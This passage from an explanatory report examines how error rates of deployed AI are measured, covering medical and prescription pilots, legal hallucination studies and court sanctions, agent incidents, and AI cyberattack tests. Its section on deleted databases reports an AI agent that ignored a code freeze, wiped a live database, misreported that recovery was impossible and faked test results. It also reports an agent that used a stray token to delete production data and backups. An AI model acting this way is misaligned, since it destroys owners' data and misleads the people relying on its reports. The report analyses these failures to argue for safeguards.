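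The trial was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. The margin of error on the difference is about 0.6 percentage points, even before allowing for each clinician having treated many patients, so the true effect could be anywhere from a reduction of 0.4 points to an increase of 0.8. If the tool lowered treatment failures by 13%, as it did treatment errors, the rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%. A trial would need about 43,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this.

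An average over all patients would also barely reflect a rare but important success. Michigan Public (2026) describes a child whom a clinical officer would have sent home if the tool had not given a warning. The officer instead referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. A few such cases, or a few serious mistakes, would barely change the failure rate among thousands of patients.

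### Prescriptions in Utah

A clinician made every decision at Penda, but Utah is testing a system in which clinicians gradually withdraw. In a pilot that began in early 2026, an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check the agent's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000.

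In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. A physician may object to a renewal that would have done no damage, so the remaining 3% is not a rate of harm. The agreement figure covers only renewals the agent recommended, so it does not show whether any patients in the other 28% went without a drug they needed. Omissions like these were the main source of severe errors in NOHARM.

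A second pilot, which began in October 2026, lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review reported that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and, for the next 400, reviews the decisions after they are made. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

If a system treats 100 patients without an error, the rule of three implies only that its error rate is probably below 3%. With 500 patients and no errors, the limit falls to 0.6%, but a rate just under 0.6% would still mean almost 300 errors in 50,000 patients. These limits are higher if reviewers miss some errors.

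Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments, so most errors should be minor and reversible, and a limit of 0.6% may be acceptable. Doctronic's agent handles drugs for which a mistake could be more serious. If there were no harmful errors among its 1,250 reviewed patients, that could put the overall rate below 0.24%. But that is an average of fewer than seven patients per drug, and seven correct renewals of a drug are compatible with an error rate of up to 35% for that drug.

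The weekly samples will add evidence slowly. If physicians checked 50 randomly chosen acne patients a week and found no errors, it would take about 50 weeks after the 500th patient to bring the limit down to 0.1%. That assumes Nolla keeps the same model for the whole year.

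## Records from deployed systems: courts, security and agents with real permissions

The physicians in Utah's pilots know how many prescriptions they reviewed, so they can calculate an error rate. Most organisations that use language models publish no such count, and the public learns of their failures one at a time, from a judge's order about an invented precedent or a founder's post about a deleted database.

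A record of a failure in a deployed system proves that the failure can happen outside a test. A good record also shows how it happened and how much damage it did. But it can't show how often the failure happens, because nobody counts the uses that went well.

### The missing denominator

The number of incidents on record is a product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × error rate × share of errors that somebody notices and reports

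The table uses invented numbers for court filings that lawyers wrote with AI.

| Year | Filings written with AI | Filings that cite an invented case | Share that a court notices | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2% (200) | 25% | 50 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.5% (500) | 40% | 200 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 1% (1,000) | 10% | 100 |

In the second year, the error rate falls by three quarters, but incidents quadruple because ten times as many filings use AI and courts have learned to look for errors. In the third year, the error rate doubles, but incidents halve because the errors are harder to spot. Someone who saw only the incident counts in the last column would misjudge whether the tools were improving in both years.

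### Tests of legal research tools

Law has a public record of errors that reached court, as well as tests in which researchers counted every answer. The best-known test, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), examined tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sold to lawyers in 2024. The tools searched a legal database and wrote an answer from what they found. The researchers wrote more than 200 queries, registered them before the test and checked the answers by hand (Magesh et al., 2024 preprint). The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. In one case, Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*.

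A tool that often fails to answer fully can have a much higher hallucination rate per complete answer than per query. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60% of queries. Since it hallucinated on at least 17% of all queries, more than two in five of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

Both companies have since released new products, so these figures are out of date. Three later studies cover newer systems. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested survey tools from Westlaw (owned by Thomson Reuters) and Lexis on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the 50 US states. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems built for research on European data protection law and a national civil code. *Legal Research Bench*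 (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) gave 13 general models tools for searching the web and US case law, and tested them on 413 open-ended questions written by practising attorneys.

| Study | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | A false or unsupported answer | 17% to 33% of queries |
| Afane and colleagues | A wrong yes or no | 36% (Lexis), 42% (Westlaw) |
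| Das and colleagues | Any claim that the evidence does not support | 8% to 48% of answers |
| Drozdov and colleagues | Any missing requirement or faulty citation | 57% to 87% of answers |

The rising numbers reflect stricter standards and harder questions, not a decline in quality. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the October test, was fully correct on 42.9% of questions but earned 85.4% of the available marks. To be fully correct, an answer had to meet every criterion on the attorneys' list, which averaged nine items, and every citation had to pass a check. Only 4.3% of runs met all the criteria but failed on citations. Across the models, answers missed at least one of the most important points on 29.5% of questions, so omissions caused far more failures than bad citations alone did.

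An AI judge graded these answers. On a sample of 45, its pass-or-fail verdicts matched the majority of three attorneys 86.7% of the time, almost as often as the individual attorneys' verdicts did. The results are weak evidence about the products lawyers buy, because those have private legal databases that the tested models lacked.

The results from Das and colleagues show how a small error rate per claim becomes a large one per answer. On data protection questions, 1.5% of the claims made by one system built on GPT-5 were unsupported, but its answers averaged 18 claims, and 20.1% of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The product rule predicts 24%. A system built on Mixtral, an older open model, had three times the error rate per claim but averaged six claims per answer, so almost the same share of its answers (21.5%) contained an error. The study also counts claims that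 the evidence contradicts. These should be a subset of the unsupported claims, but in some of the civil code results they exceed the total, so the study's severity figures should be read with caution.

In the study by Afane and colleagues, the two commercial tools made opposite errors. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. The Lexis tool found only 29%. A missed law, like an omission in medical advice, is harder to catch than a false "yes", which comes with a citation to check.

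The answer key came from the US Department of Labor, whose attorneys had overlooked some laws. Afane and colleagues corrected the key only when scoring STARA, a tool that some of them had helped develop. The correction raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. Their figures imply that about 136 of the 181 "yes" answers first marked wrong were right. If Westlaw's tool had also answered "yes" in those 136 cases, the corrected key would raise its accuracy from 58% to about 66%.

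Suppliers can also keep their products out of published tests. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared three legal tools and ChatGPT with human lawyers, and the AI systems scored higher. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the supplier vLex agreed to take part and then withdrew. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major supplier took part but kept its results private. The published scores may therefore be higher than the market average.

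### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the main public record of AI errors in court. His database normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. He warns that it does not cover all fake citations or all uses of AI. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and covers the United States best because its court records are easier to obtain. The database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

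Other trackers use different rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), which reached 100 cases in October, includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

Charlotin's counts for 2026 fall from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools, but the decline may be partly due to delays in adding cases to the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves 944 from earlier years, so Charlotin must have added about 230 of those after 2025 ended. A similar delay in 2026 would make the counts for the latest quarters too low.

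The longer record resembles the first two years of the invented example. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were invented or mismatched, compared with 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, used Charlotin's file to count the US cases involving lawyers, and found four in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025. Recorded cases rose about fiftyfold between 2023 and 2025, while the tested error rate fell by about three quarters.

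The two sets of figures don't measure the same thing, since lawyers also use other tools and may check what they file. But the error rate in unchecked drafts is high. The documents in this experiment averaged about 11 citations, so at 6.57% per citation, about half would contain at least one false citation if errors were independent. Liu and colleagues did not count real cases cited for points they don't support, so the full error rate is higher.

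Automatic checkers miss some errors and raise many false alarms. On excerpts with planted errors, an agent built on GPT-5 found 84.4% of them, but its other published score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It found only 52.8% of wrong page references. Courts probably also miss subtle errors more often than invented cases, so the database would probably shrink if models began making subtle errors instead of inventing cases.

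The database also can't show which tool is safest. By Vaquill AI's count, only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name a tool, and about half of those name ChatGPT or a GPT model. That could be because ChatGPT makes more mistakes or because more lawyers use it.

Some of those 587 entries record no punishment, and 116 record a professional sanction. Where an entry gives a sum of money, which may include the opponent's costs, the median is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and said that earlier disclosure might have brought lighter sanctions. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*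 reports that the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had already promised not to repeat the mistake. Errors have also reached judges' decisions. Colombia's Supreme Court quashed an order after a judge relied on false quotations.

Courts are also changing their rules. Florida now requires filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that deal with hallucinations, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Such rules may reduce errors, but they also give judges a reason to look for them, which could raise the number of recorded cases at first.

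### Two deleted databases

Opposing lawyers have a motive to find each other's mistakes, and courts record them. Nobody has a comparable role when an AI agent damages a company's systems, so the public record consists mainly of accounts that companies chose to publish.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit and posting the results daily. The application stored records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but the agent still ran a command that wiped the live database. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent said the deletion could not be undone, but he tried the restore function and it worked. The agent had also produced fictional records and false test results earlier in the project.

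The main missing safeguard was a barrier between development and live data. The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent could still delete everything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company then began separating development and live databases automatically, and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

SWE-bench could not have measured this failure, because its tasks use disposable copies of public code, with no customer data to lose and no instruction to stop work. Zhao, Li and colleagues found made-up evidence of success in failed runs, which is closer to this agent's false test results, though no owner was relying on that evidence.

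The second case happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor was doing routine work in a test environment when a login failed. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The agent used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway's system accepted it for any operation. A single command took about nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored with it.

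The newest separate backup was three months old, so PocketOS's customers had to reconstruct recent bookings from other records until Railway recovered the data. Railway later changed the command to delay deletions.

Several safeguards were missing. A token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion, a confirmation step might have prevented it, and backups stored elsewhere would have made it much less serious. None of these safeguards depended on the model behaving correctly. Different companies were responsible for them, so testing the model alone would not have revealed that they were missing.

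*SABER*, the safety benchmark for coding agents, measures part of this failure. If agents in daily use took unsafe actions as often as those that Rahman and colleagues audited, a company that ran 1,000 sessions a week would have about 26 such actions in that time. The small number of public disasters neither confirms nor refutes that estimate, because most unsafe actions may destroy nothing of value, and owners may not disclose the others. The damage from an unsafe action depends on permissions and backups, which differ between companies.

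### Simulated and observed attacks

In security, a test and a report on real attacks appeared a week apart and gave very different impressions. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results from its hardest simulated company network, which was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without help in every completed run, and both did original security research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

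On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop reported that the centre considered these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and believed good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

The two findings are compatible because almost every condition differed. The institute tested what the strongest models could do with their safeguards turned off and no active defenders, and by mistake it gave them extra access at the start. The centre described what attackers commonly do, mostly with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, against organisations that may have had staff watching for intruders.

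The 100% rate therefore does not carry over to defended networks, and nobody has published a rate for them. Even within the simulation, the rate has a margin of error. Ten successes in ten runs, for instance, would be compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

A much lower success rate could still matter, because an attacker can try again. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. If defenders cut its success rate to one attempt in 20, a success would cost about $3,400 on average, provided that the failed attempts did not alert anyone. The risk of detection is the main thing a test without defenders leaves out.

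The centre's account, by contrast, covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and novel attacks may be harder to notice than familiar ones. It also describes the past few months, so it is a poor guide to what will happen once attackers have models as capable as those in the simulation. Repeating the simulation with active defenders and the models attackers now use would make the two kinds of evidence more comparable.

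### Turning incidents into rates

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in papers from 2025 were hallucinated. Because the total number of references is known, we can calculate a minimum rate. If all 111 million references had come from 2025, one in 755 would have been hallucinated. Only some came from that year, so the true rate for 2025 must be higher.

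Courts could estimate how often filings cite invented cases by checking a random sample. If clerks drew 3,000 filings at random, checked every citation and found invented cases in 30 filings, the rate would be 1%, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. That rate would include errors that no opponent had noticed. To calculate a separate rate for AI, the courts would also need to know which filings were prepared with it.

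The companies that run agents hold the records. They could publish the number of sessions, how many of those had access to live systems, and how many ended in damage. Waymo's crash figures are useful because the company also reports the miles its cars have driven.

Such reports would become informative much sooner if they included near misses. Suppose agents complete 100,000 sessions without losing any data. By the rule of three, the rate of loss could still be as high as three per 100,000. Now suppose the logs also record 40 unwanted deletions that a confirmation step blocked, and in separate tests that step fails once in 100 times. The expected rate of loss is then about 0.4 per 100,000 sessions. This estimate assumes that the step is no more likely to fail on real deletions than in the tests, which is doubtful if users approve requests without reading them.

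Companies would also have to use the same severity scale. Lemkin and Crane both got their data back, so their incidents would rate as minor on a scale based only on lasting damage, but as grave on one based on what could have happened. Reports could give both grades, much as Rabanser and colleagues measure the frequency of violations separately from their severity. Reports would also have to name the model version and its permissions, because a rate that pools a year of different models, only some of them with access to live data, would not describe any system a company could buy.
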